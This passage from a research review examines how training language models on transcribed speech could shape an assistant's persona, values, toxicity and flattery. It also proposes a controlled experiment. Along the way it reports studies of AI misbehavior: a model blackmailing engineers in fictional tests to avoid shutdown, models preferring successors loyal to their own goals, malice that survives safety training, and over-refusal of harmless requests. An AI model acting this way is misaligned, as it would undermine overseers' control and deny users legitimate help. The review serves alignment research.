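The directions for traits such as malice and flattery form early in training, which shows that a model needs little text to represent these traits and doesn't need recorded speech to learn what they are. The rest of the data mix may still matter, because the directions changed a good deal after they first formed. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. Finding a direction shows only that a model can express a trait. Speech could change how often the model does so unprompted, even if it doesn't change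 that ability.

The result also doesn't mean that speech would have to come first in training to have an effect. If a developer mixes sources evenly and a tenth of the text is speech, a tenth of the first 0.22 percent will be speech too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues left the role of the data mix to future work. Apertus and Olmo 3 differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the mix.

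### What first-person talk could change

People in recordings often say "I", mention their sore knees and difficult children, and address the listener as "you". Assistants trained mostly on written text already talk as if they were human sometimes. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

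Nobody has measured whether training on speech would make these observed cases more common. It probably would in a base model, since a character who talks like a podcast guest is likely to have a body and a family. The effect on a finished assistant should be smaller, because post-training teaches the model early on that the Assistant is an AI, and developers can correct false claims of human experience directly.

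The evidence on emotion is better. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that software could detect emotional content in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in that of post-trained ones. Alignment training rearranged the representations but did not create them. Written text is therefore enough to teach a model about feelings, and speech might mainly change how readily the Assistant expresses them. A developer could respond by training the Assistant to deny having feelings. Marks and colleagues warn, based on the persona account, that the model might then learn to play a character who hides its feelings.

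Training on speech has less room to make an assistant politer. Of the four traits that Moskvoretskii's team studied, impoliteness was the only one that supervised fine-tuning suppressed, so that stage already makes the assistant courteous. Training on talk between friends might instead change the kind of warmth the assistant shows, with more teasing and familiarity, though this is an inference.

Humor has more room to change, since it was so weak in Olmo 3's base model. People joke a lot in conversation, so a model trained on more transcribed conversation might learn to joke sooner or better. This too is a guess, because much spoken humor depends on timing and tone, which transcripts lose.

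The argument about users' attachment has the most untested steps. Research supports the first step, that some listeners come to feel they know a podcast host. No research supports the other three, which are that a base model could learn the host's manner, post-training could preserve it, and users could respond to the assistant as listeners do to the host. The risk would be greater if a developer rewarded the model for holding users' attention. Marks and colleagues describe how a model could then learn to switch to whichever persona a user finds most engaging, even if none of the personas aims to be engaging. A model trained on speech would have more charming personas to choose from.

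Speech could also teach a model more consistent characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A podcast with 600 episodes of 6,000 words each contains 3.6 million words, much of it from the same one or two hosts, while a typical web article has a page or two by its author. This advantage depends on the transcripts having speaker labels.

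### Which speakers an assistant would resemble

Some speakers may influence an assistant much more than others. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short invented stories about people and tested them in ordinary chats. In one experiment, 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character who responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. After training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it.

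Another experiment paired helpful characters with dismissive ones. When someone told them not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the two topics. The assistant copied the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 percent. When the researchers instructed it to act dismissively, the pattern reversed. The assistant also copied characters with signs of an elite university, such as a mug, in 49.6 percent of cases, compared with 21.7 percent for otherwise identical characters from less prestigious universities.

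These results complicate the persona account. The assistant still identified as an AI, but it took on habits of human characters it had only written about. Habits seem to spread between similar characters, which should not happen if post-training simply selected a ready-made character.

If the same holds for recorded speech, polite and knowledgeable speakers would have more influence than their share of the hours suggests. Lecturers and doctors on advice programs would influence the model more than rude political hosts. A friendly, confident host who recommends a useless supplement is more worrying than a rude one. In the study, characters who seemed helpful but gave harmful advice had less influence than honest helpers. But a model can presumably tell the two apart only if it recognizes the advice as harmful, which is harder when no correction appears elsewhere in its training data.

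The stories were invented for the purpose and came at the end of training, mostly as replies in the assistant's format. The same traits would probably have much less effect if they were scattered through billions of words of real speech.

### Text about AI

Some training text describes AI systems, and a model could take it as a guide to how the Assistant should behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from the same text without the documents that mentioned AI or hostile nonhuman minds, which were about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 percent of tokens. These documents showed the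 AI behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

The base models then chose between two actions in each of thousands of scenarios, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
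|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of bad AI cause harm is weaker than it first appears. On one set of scenarios, adding these stories only brought the model's rate of bad choices to half, the rate that guessing would produce. On the other set, it had no effect. The benefit of good examples was much larger, and it carried over to scenarios the documents hadn't covered.

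Anthropic similarly attributes some of its models' past misbehavior mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to the news article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that the misbehavior included blackmailing engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Further training on material that included stories of an AI behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

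Podcasts and videos contain plenty of talk about AI, from product reviews to long interviews about human extinction. Tice's team drew some of its test scenarios from podcast interviews. The podcast audits described earlier measured false claims, politics and toxic language, but not whether speakers describe AI as helpful or dangerous. So they can't show whether adding speech would make a model's picture of AI better or worse.

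The amount of AI discussion in transcribed speech is also likely to be modest. If speech made up a tenth of a training mix, one spoken word in ten would have to come from a discussion of AI to match the 1 percent in Tice's experiment. General collections of talk surely contain far less, though a collection of technology podcasts might not. Speech recognition errors would further weaken some of the associations. If a recognizer transcribes "Claude" as "cloud", the remark is separated from the model it describes, and a filter that searches for the name will miss it.

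### Values and toxic language in pretraining

Minder and colleagues wrote the values they wanted more directly into the pretraining text. A language model added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the documents, commenting on their content in light of a written list of principles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training text. Each one followed a special marker that later introduced the assistant's replies.

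A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens made the risky choice in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often when it saw reflections throughout pretraining than when it saw none. Adding the reflections only in the last part of pretraining did not produce this improvement, but it did make the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful answers. For a smaller model trained on a fifth as much text, the improvement in the dilemmas was only about 2 points, so small experiments can miss effects of this kind.

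Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered less. After post-training, their model made bad choices 13.2 percent of the time if it had seen the good examples throughout base-model training, and 15.2 percent if it had seen them only in the final 1 percent. Timing may have mattered less because their documents closely matched many of the test scenarios, while Minder's reflections did not target the dilemmas.

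The first-person form of the reflections also mattered. On a test of the written principles, the smaller model did little better with third-person reflections than with none. Speakers often talk about themselves, but that may not give recorded speech an advantage over articles. The reflections consistently expressed one set of values and came after the assistant's marker, while podcast guests hold many different values and nothing in a transcript identifies any of them as the assistant.

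Minder and colleagues compared their models with SafeLM, whose developers had filtered web text, rewritten unsafe documents, added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and tagged harmful passages. SafeLM resisted attacks better than Minder's smaller models with reflections but refused 33.2 percent of harmless requests, about twice their rate. When Minder's team applied their own fine-tuning to SafeLM's base model, its refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3 percent and attacks succeeded more often. Much of the finished model's caution had evidently come from post-training.

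The benefit of removing recordings with insults and slurs is uncertain. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce such language but worse at recognizing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text instead. They trained versions of a one-billion-parameter model on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive forum, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the total. The table shows how toxic the models' output was on one test, scored from 0 to 100.

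| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxic language | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak adjustment of internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Adding toxic text to the training data made the base model more toxic, but after every treatment it was less toxic than the model trained on clean data. The researchers think that training on more toxic text makes a model represent toxicity more distinctly, so it is easier to suppress. The benefit shrank when toxic text exceeded about 10 percent of the training data.

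Ordinary podcasts would contain a much smaller share of toxic speech. The left-leaning political shows described earlier averaged 2.3 highly toxic segments per episode, each up to a minute long. In 40-minute episodes, that is at most 6 percent of the talk. If such shows made up a tenth of a training mix, the toxic segments would be at most about 0.6 percent of it. At that level, they are unlikely to ruin a finished assistant or help it much.

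### Whether post-training erases the effects

Tice's good examples still had a benefit after all four models went through the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training). When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained with good examples made bad choices 9 percent of the time, and the one trained on ordinary text did so 34 percent of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, similarly found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. In Kutasov's study, models that started out better aligned than others were still better aligned after a round of reinforcement learning.

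The bad examples had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model that had read about misbehaving AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Li and Chen found the same pattern with toxic text, which led to more bad behavior in the base model but less after treatment. Supervised fine-tuning also seems to erase much of what a model learns in pretraining about when to give in to a user.

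A model can also pass the usual tests while keeping what it learned before. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) took models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained them on helpful and harmless examples. The malicious answers became rarer on standard tests but persisted when the prompt set up a coding task. These models learned the malicious behavior in fine-tuning, so what a model learns from pretraining text may not persist in the same way.

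Minder's team found a more direct sign that material from pretraining can survive fine-tuning. When they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular principle, the model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining still cited such principles at 21 percent of the usual rate, while the model without reflections never did.

However, it made better choices in moral dilemmas only when the fine-tuning answers were in the same style as the reflections. Later training on 60,000 chemistry examples raised the success rate of one set of attacks from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent in all the models. The model with early reflections also lost some, but not all, of its lead in values. Mixing in a small amount of the earlier safety data largely prevented the damage.

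The experiments that changed the pretraining text used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that Tice's study left open whether the effects persist in leading models after training on reasoning. The experiments also used text chosen or written to have an effect, such as thousands of documents about one scenario. Recorded speech is much more varied, so its effect on values should be weaker and easier to override.

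Minder's result on style suggests that an effect could still appear when fine-tuning examples resemble conversation. Most fine-tuning examples look like polished written answers instead. If a developer fine-tunes a voice assistant on relaxed, spoken-style replies, the assistant may show more of the character that the base model learned from speech, including traits that nobody tested for in the written version.

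### Speech that shows people helping one another

Training on transcribed speech might also improve an assistant's character. Unlike an edited article, which gives only the final version of an explanation, a recorded lesson shows what happens when an explanation fails, as in this invented example from a tutor.

> Sorry, I went too fast there. Forget the formula for a minute. You've got three bags with four apples in each. How many apples is that? Good. So that's all the formula was doing.

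In one recording, a tutor notices a problem, takes the blame and tries something easier. Other recordings show a nurse calming a frightened patient, a caller apologizing to a brother, or a mechanic explaining a repair for the third time. Fiction contains such scenes too, but writers usually shorten them because an entire lesson or apology is slow to read.

Two of the experiments support this hope indirectly. In Tice's study, adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI. *Story Imprinting* showed that assistants take on traits from helpful people, including attitudes that the people never state. In one set of stories, a helper's body language hinted that they enjoyed working on spreadsheets and disliked giving emotional support. A model trained on these stories chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral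 stories and 16 percent after stories with the opposite hints. A model might likewise pick up a teacher's patience from many lessons in which nobody mentions it.

Transcripts would convey less of this than the stories did. They have no narrator to describe a kind look, and they omit a gentle tone of voice and many of the false starts that show someone searching for a better explanation. Lectures and tutorials are easy to find, but recordings of people apologizing to or comforting each other are scarcer because people mostly do this in private.

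## Data preparation choices that would change the outcome

A developer can give a model a patient tutor's lesson as a word-for-word dialogue, as one unbroken block of text, or as an article that never mentions the pupil. The developer also decides how much transcribed speech to use and when in training to use it. These decisions could affect what the model learns as much as the choice of recordings does.

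### How much speech, and when

Two studies from 2026 varied the share of informal or spoken text and measured the effects. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) continued pretraining nine open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French. They trained one version of each model only on formal text (literature, news and encyclopedia articles) and another only on informal text, mostly from web forums. They then asked the models to choose the right meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten options.

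Informal text lowered the scores of eight of the nine models, by 4 points on average. Formal text raised the scores of the weaker models, by as much as 8.2 points, but slightly lowered those of the two strongest. On a similar test of standard French expressions, informal text raised the score of every model. No model's score on a test of Québec French grammar changed by more than 2 points with either kind of text.

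This is poor evidence that speech harms a model's grasp of a dialect, because transcribed speech made up only about 2 percent of the informal text. When the team removed speech and YouTube comments from the full mix for one model, CroissantLLM, its score on the expressions stayed at 33.7 percent. Removing literature lowered it to 28.3 percent. The literature consists of older works, which probably contain more of the traditional expressions in the test than forum posts do. The amount of text mattered much less than its source, since doubling an even mix of formal and informal text to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points.

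Speech had a much clearer effect in Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues (2026), *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*. They fine-tuned models to translate between Portuguese and Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers. They scored translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained only on written sources scored about 23 on transcribed conversation. After they added 3,408 sentence pairs, 1,156 of them from transcribed conversation, scores on conversation rose to 47 for translation into Nheengatu and 50 for translation into Portuguese. Scores for translating legal and dictionary text into Nheengatu changed by less than a point.

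Speech made up less than 9 percent of the enlarged training set. The gain was confined to conversation, which suggests that speech caused most of it, though the other new pairs, which came from dictionaries and school books, may also have contributed.

Neither result gives a reliable estimate for pretraining from scratch. Both teams started with trained models and added the new text last, so no later text could dilute its effect. Khan's team also froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones, which may have made the changes smaller. A translation model scores higher when it matches the register of the reference translation, whereas a base model has to infer the register from its prompt. Also, 30 million tokens is only about 2,500 hours of speech.

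Some of the harm probably wouldn't carry over either, because a model trained on all its sources together from the start should forget less. Training CroissantLLM on formal Québec text lowered its score on yes-or-no questions about French passages from 56.2 to 37.7 percent. For a version trained on the even mix, replacing half of the Québec text with standard French raised the score from 40.8 to 50.1 percent. The finding most likely to carry over is that one source can improve one ability and damage another, which an average score would hide.

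The evidence is mixed on when in training transcripts should appear. Kandpal and colleagues trained one version of their model in three stages, with patents and other very large sources first, the usual mix second and selected high-quality sources last. Only the second stage included YouTube transcripts. This version averaged 53.5 percent on knowledge, reasoning and coding tests, compared with 53.8 percent for a version trained on the usual mix throughout.

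Values may depend more on timing. Minder's written reflections improved moral choices only when the model saw them throughout pretraining, although Tice's stories of well-behaved AI worked almost as well when they were added only in the last 1 percent of training. Transcripts used late in training should have more influence per token on how a base model writes than those used early. A developer who wants a model to learn the facts in recordings but not the speaking style could therefore use transcripts early and finish with edited prose, though nobody has tested this with speech.

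### Disfluencies and speaker labels

Keeping fillers, repetitions and self-corrections preserves signs of doubt and examples of people catching their own mistakes, while deleting them fits more content into each token. A developer who wants to keep them needs a speech recognizer trained to transcribe every sound, because most recognizers omit them.

No published pretraining experiment is known to compare verbatim transcripts with cleaned ones. A reasonable compromise would be to delete "um" but keep corrections such as "Monday, no, Tuesday", because they show a change of mind and clumsy editing could leave the wrong day. A finished assistant is unlikely to fill its answers with "um", because supervised fine-tuning could easily remove the habit.

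Speaker labels keep each person's opinions separate and show that a "yeah" came from a listener. The backchannel fine-tuning study described earlier used labeled speakers, but it didn't test the same dialogues without labels. If a label is wrong, the text attributes one person's opinion to another.

A label such as "Speaker 1" separates the turns within a recording. If each host kept the same label across episodes, a model could connect what that host says over several years. This might teach the model to portray characters more consistently, but it would also make personal details about the host easier to gather.

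The length of the labeled segments matters for models that process sound. Diarization software often splits one person's turn into several segments, and Udandarao and colleagues compared keeping these segments (5.2 seconds on average) with merging them (19.2 seconds). The shorter segments raised accuracy on spoken questions from 37.6 to 40.7 percent but made almost no difference on written tests. Their model switched between audio and text at segment boundaries, so it probably benefited from switching more often. A text model's developer doesn't have this reason to split turns and would do better to mark only changes of speaker.

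### Filtering by the recognizer's confidence

A speech recognizer assigns a probability to each word it writes, and a developer can discard passages where the average is low. This removes a lot of garbled text, but also accurate transcripts of dialect, unusual names and overlapping talk, because the recognizer assigns them low probabilities too. It also keeps errors that have high probabilities. For example, a common name written in place of a rare one may well have a higher probability than the correct name.

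Agreement between speech recognizers is a better guide to accuracy, but it doesn't reveal errors they share. Udandarao's team transcribed each recording with three systems and combined the results by voting. For one remark, the systems produced "it was a compliment", "it as a compliment" and "it's compliment", and the combined version matched the first. The team also discarded any transcript in which the same run of 15 tokens appeared more than five times, which catches most repetition loops.

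Filters designed for other noisy text may not catch transcription errors. Kandpal and colleagues removed badly scanned book pages by checking how common their words were, but they didn't apply this filter to YouTube transcripts. It would have caught few errors there, because a speech recognizer's mistakes are usually real words.

Any single confidence cutoff also changes whose speech remains. A developer could instead keep the 80 percent of passages with the highest confidence scores within each accent group. That would preserve each group's share of the hours, but it would let in more errors from the groups that recognizers transcribe worst. It would also require a reliable way to identify accents.

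### Labeling the source

A developer can put a label in front of a text to tell a model where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labeled web pages with their domain names, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model learned to predict the page but not the label. With 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion training tokens, it matched the average test score of a model trained on 240 billion tokens without labels.

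A model can come to depend on the labels. One trained only on labeled pages averaged 50.3 percent when tested without a label, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained without any labels. Leaving the labels off for the last tenth of training raised the average to 56.7 percent, and mixing in a tenth of unlabeled pages throughout raised it to 56.4 percent.

Carraro and colleagues had the same problem when they put the tag "[fala]", Portuguese for "speech", in front of conversational sentences. The tag raised the conversation score by 2.34 points and lowered the legal text score by 0.74, both more than the usual variation between runs. But when the tag was missing, the conversation score fell to 26, compared with about 46 for models trained without tags. The team rejected the tag for general use because a translation system would have to identify conversational sentences itself. Leaving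 the tag off some conversational sentences during training might have prevented the drop, as it did for Gao's team.

A single label for all speech may be too broad to speed up learning. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with full web addresses as labels needed 60 billion tokens to match the score of one trained ordinarily on 100 billion, provided that the test prompts included worked examples. Labels for 24 broad topics and 24 formats gave no such benefit, and the team couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao's method. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, showed that more detailed labels for topic or quality do speed up training.

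Labeling each transcript with the name of its podcast or channel would probably be more useful than labeling it "speech". The name may not have to be real. When Gao's team replaced each domain name with a random string, the labels worked just as well, so their main benefit seems to come from showing which documents belong together.

Broad labels are still useful for controlling what a model writes. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* adjusts the probability of each possible next token x as follows:

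P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · (P₁(x) / P₀(x))^γ

Here P₀ is the probability without a label, P₁ is the probability with it, and γ sets the strength of the label's effect. Suppose "yeah" has a probability of 2 percent without a speech label and 8 percent with one. At γ = 1, the result is 8 percent. At γ = 1.5, the value the team mostly used, it is 2 × 4^1.5 = 16 percent before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A developer could apply a speech label this way when a user wants natural dialogue and leave it out otherwise.

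Labels may also limit where a source's habits appear. Gao's model wrote less toxic text after a Wikipedia label, and its accuracy on common-sense questions was 7.3 percentage points higher after a trivia site's label than after that of the abusive forum 4chan. A speech label might keep a podcast host's manner out of answers to unlabeled prompts. But Gao's team didn't study post-training, and if the unlabeled text at the end of training includes transcripts, the model will learn to produce that manner without a label.

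### Rewriting transcripts as prose

The most drastic choice is to have another language model rewrite each transcript. Developers already do this with web pages. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes one prompt for rewriting text in clear, well-structured English like Wikipedia's and another for turning it into questions and answers.

Rephrasing can work well for general ability. According to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a 2024 method called WRAP improved pretraining by rephrasing web text in several styles. In the paper's own tests, every rephrasing method beat a collection of text that a model had written from scratch. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 1,000 trained models, in which models trained on a mix with about 30 percent synthetic text learned substantially faster.

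Those studies started with written text. More can be lost from a transcript, as in this invented passage from a radio phone-in, where the speech recognizer has misheard the drug name furosemide.

> My mum were on them water tablets, the frozen mide, and I think, I might be wrong, it were them that made her dizzy. Doctor said no. But I were there. She come off them and she were right as rain.

A model asked for clear, encyclopedic English might write this.

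Diuretics such as furosemide may make some patients dizzy. The dizziness often resolves when they stop the medication, but patients should consult a healthcare professional before changing their treatment.

| | Transcript | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Error | "the frozen mide" | corrected to "furosemide" |
| Hedge | "I think, I might be wrong" | "may", "in some patients" |
| Dialect | "my mum were", "them water tablets", "she come off" | none |
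| Speaker's stance | disagrees with the doctor because she was there | none |
| Added material | | advice to consult a professional |

Correcting the drug's name improved the text, but the same step removed almost everything that identified it as one person's account. The caller was unsure what had made her mother dizzy, whereas the rewritten version hedges about how many patients have the side effect, which the caller never mentioned. The rewriting model also added the closing advice. The result would have read just as smoothly if the model had guessed the wrong drug.

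A model trained on a million such passages would learn some pharmacology and a cautious, impersonal style, but very little about how people in the north of England talk, or how someone stands by what she saw while admitting she could be wrong.

Measurements on rewritten web text show the same loss of variety. *Recycling the Web* (2025) found that rewritten text has fewer distinct pairs of neighboring words than the same amount of web text. In its map of documents by similarity, the Wikipedia-style rewrites mostly formed their own cluster. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) observes that messages written by one model share a style while people's messages vary, and trains a second model to make the first model's messages sound more human. That could restore variety to a set of rewritten transcripts, but it would not recover each caller's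 own way of speaking.

A developer can reduce the damage by asking the model to correct only obvious recognition errors and leave the grammar and hedges alone. The developer would need to check the result, since language models tend to change more than a person would when revising text. Mixing the rewritten versions with the originals, as *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* does, would also preserve some of what rewriting removes.

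### An experiment that would separate the causes

A model trained on podcasts might flatter users more than one trained on web pages because of the way podcasters talk, the subjects they discuss, the opinions they hold or speech recognition errors. To separate these causes, a researcher could train six versions of one model that differ only in a fixed share of their pretraining text, such as a tenth.

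| Version | Text in the share that differs |
|---|---|
| Automatic | automatic transcripts |
| Corrected | human-corrected transcripts of the same recordings |
| Rewritten speech | the corrected transcripts, rewritten as prose |
| Matched web | web pages on the same topics |
| Rewritten web | the matched web pages, rewritten by the same model |
| Ordinary web | a random sample of web pages |

Automatic and Corrected differ only in recognition errors, so comparing them shows the effect of those errors. Comparing Matched web with Ordinary web shows the effect of topic. Rewritten speech and Rewritten web share the same topics and machine style, so any difference between them would come mainly from what the speakers and web authors claim and believe.

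Register takes one more step. Corrected and Rewritten speech differ in register, but the second also contains the rewriting model's own style. The two web versions show how much that style matters when the original was already prose, so the researcher can subtract it:

effect of register = (Corrected − Rewritten speech) − (Matched web − Rewritten web)

Suppose the four models defer to a user's mistaken claim 60, 52, 53 and 51 percent of the time, in the order of the formula. The effect of register is then (60 − 52) − (53 − 51) = 6 percentage points, assuming the rewriting model's style affects both kinds of text equally. "Register" here also includes hedges, dialect and conversational habits, because rewriting removes them together.

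Transcripts need to be matched with web pages by topic because recordings and web pages cover different subjects. Udandarao's team found that entertainment, sports, religion and social life dominated its web audio, which was mostly podcasts, interviews and talk shows, with very little on science, health or finance. Matching by broad subject isn't enough, since a political podcast and a policy paper are both about politics. Pairing each transcript with the closest web page would be better.

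*Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), a study of Portuguese web text, notes that rewritten documents can differ substantially in length from the originals. If the rewritten transcripts are half as long, the researcher can either use the same recordings and make up the difference with shared web text, or use twice as many recordings. Training a model each way would show whether the choice matters.

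The corrected transcripts are the hardest part to get, because nobody can correct hundreds of thousands of hours by hand. The million hours that Ngo and colleagues kept come with transcripts that mostly seem to be written by people, and running Whisper on the same audio would produce automatic transcripts to compare them with. This comparison would underestimate the harm that errors do, because the team had already discarded transcripts that disagreed badly with a machine's. A smaller set of carefully corrected recordings could show how large the underestimate is.

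### What to measure before and after post-training

All six versions should get the same fine-tuning examples and the same preference training, with one reward model that was not built from any of the six. The researcher should test each version before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and at the end of post-training. An effect that disappears after fine-tuning would matter to people who use base models but hardly at all to users of an assistant.

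- **Sycophancy:** how far a user's claim or objection, compared with a neutral remark, shifts the probability of the correct answer on questions where all versions start out equally confident.
- **Dialect bias:** how the model judges the writers of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect.
- **Expressed confidence:** how often answers with "I think" or "definitely" are correct.
- **Self-description:** how often the model claims a body, a family or a past when a question invites it to.
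- **Opinions:** answers to survey questions, compared with the views expressed in each version's training text.

For base models, the probabilities of fixed answers are a more reliable test than free text, which is often incoherent in small models. Measuring how well a model predicts new text can't replace these tests. In the Québec study, removing literature from the training data gave CroissantLLM its best score for predicting unseen Québec French but nearly its worst score on Québec expressions. Test material also has to be clean. Carraro and colleagues found that models trained on cleaned text lost points when the reference translations still contained the old formatting errors. A model trained on corrected transcripts could lose points in the same way.

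Measuring the effect of the speakers requires further versions of the training data that keep the topic and format constant. One model could be trained on home-repair tutorials by Scottish speakers and another on similar tutorials by speakers from the south of England, both with human-corrected transcripts so that unequal error rates don't distort the result. Each group should include several separate sets of people, since a few unusual hosts can dominate a collection. Another test would measure the effect of correct speaker labels by training two models on identical transcripts, one with correct labels and the other with shuffled labels.

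### How many runs and how large a model

Two models trained on the same text will differ somewhat by chance, because a random seed determines their starting weights and the order of the text. Carraro and colleagues required three seeds for each choice after two results from single runs failed to replicate. Gao's team had the resources for only one run per experiment.

The number of seeds needed depends on how much repeated runs vary. If the standard deviation between runs is σ and each version has n runs, a difference between two versions is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level when it exceeds

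t · σ · √(2/n)

where t is a standard value that falls as n grows. If σ is 2 percentage points, the difference has to exceed 4.5 points with three seeds, 2.9 with five and 1.9 with ten. A true effect exactly that large would still go undetected about half the time. Three seeds would thus be enough to estimate σ and find large effects, and five would be a sensible minimum for the main comparisons. Giving all six versions the same seeds, with the shared text in the same order, should remove some of the noise. Repeating only the post-training is much cheaper, but it can't show how much pretraining runs vary.

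A first round of experiments could use Kandpal and colleagues' setup for comparing datasets, which trains models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens. Based on the compute used in the register experiment described earlier, each run would take about 3,000 GPU-hours, so six versions with five seeds each would take about 90,000. Making speech a third of the text would require roughly 780,000 of the million hours of recordings. It makes sense to start with a share this large because if a third has no measurable effect, a tenth is unlikely to have one at the same scale.

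Models of that size should be adequate for measuring register, associations with dialect and shifts in answer probabilities, but they are too weak to establish how a finished assistant would behave. Minder's early reflections had much less effect in a smaller model trained on less text, so a null result in the first round wouldn't rule out an effect in larger models.

A second round could therefore train the two or three most informative versions at about 7 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, close to the scale of Tice's study. Each run would need about 20 times the computation of a register run, or about 220,000 GPU-hours. A tenth of the text would be 50 billion tokens, or about four passes through the million hours of transcripts. Two versions with three seeds each would take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, which is probably too much for most universities but not for a large AI company.
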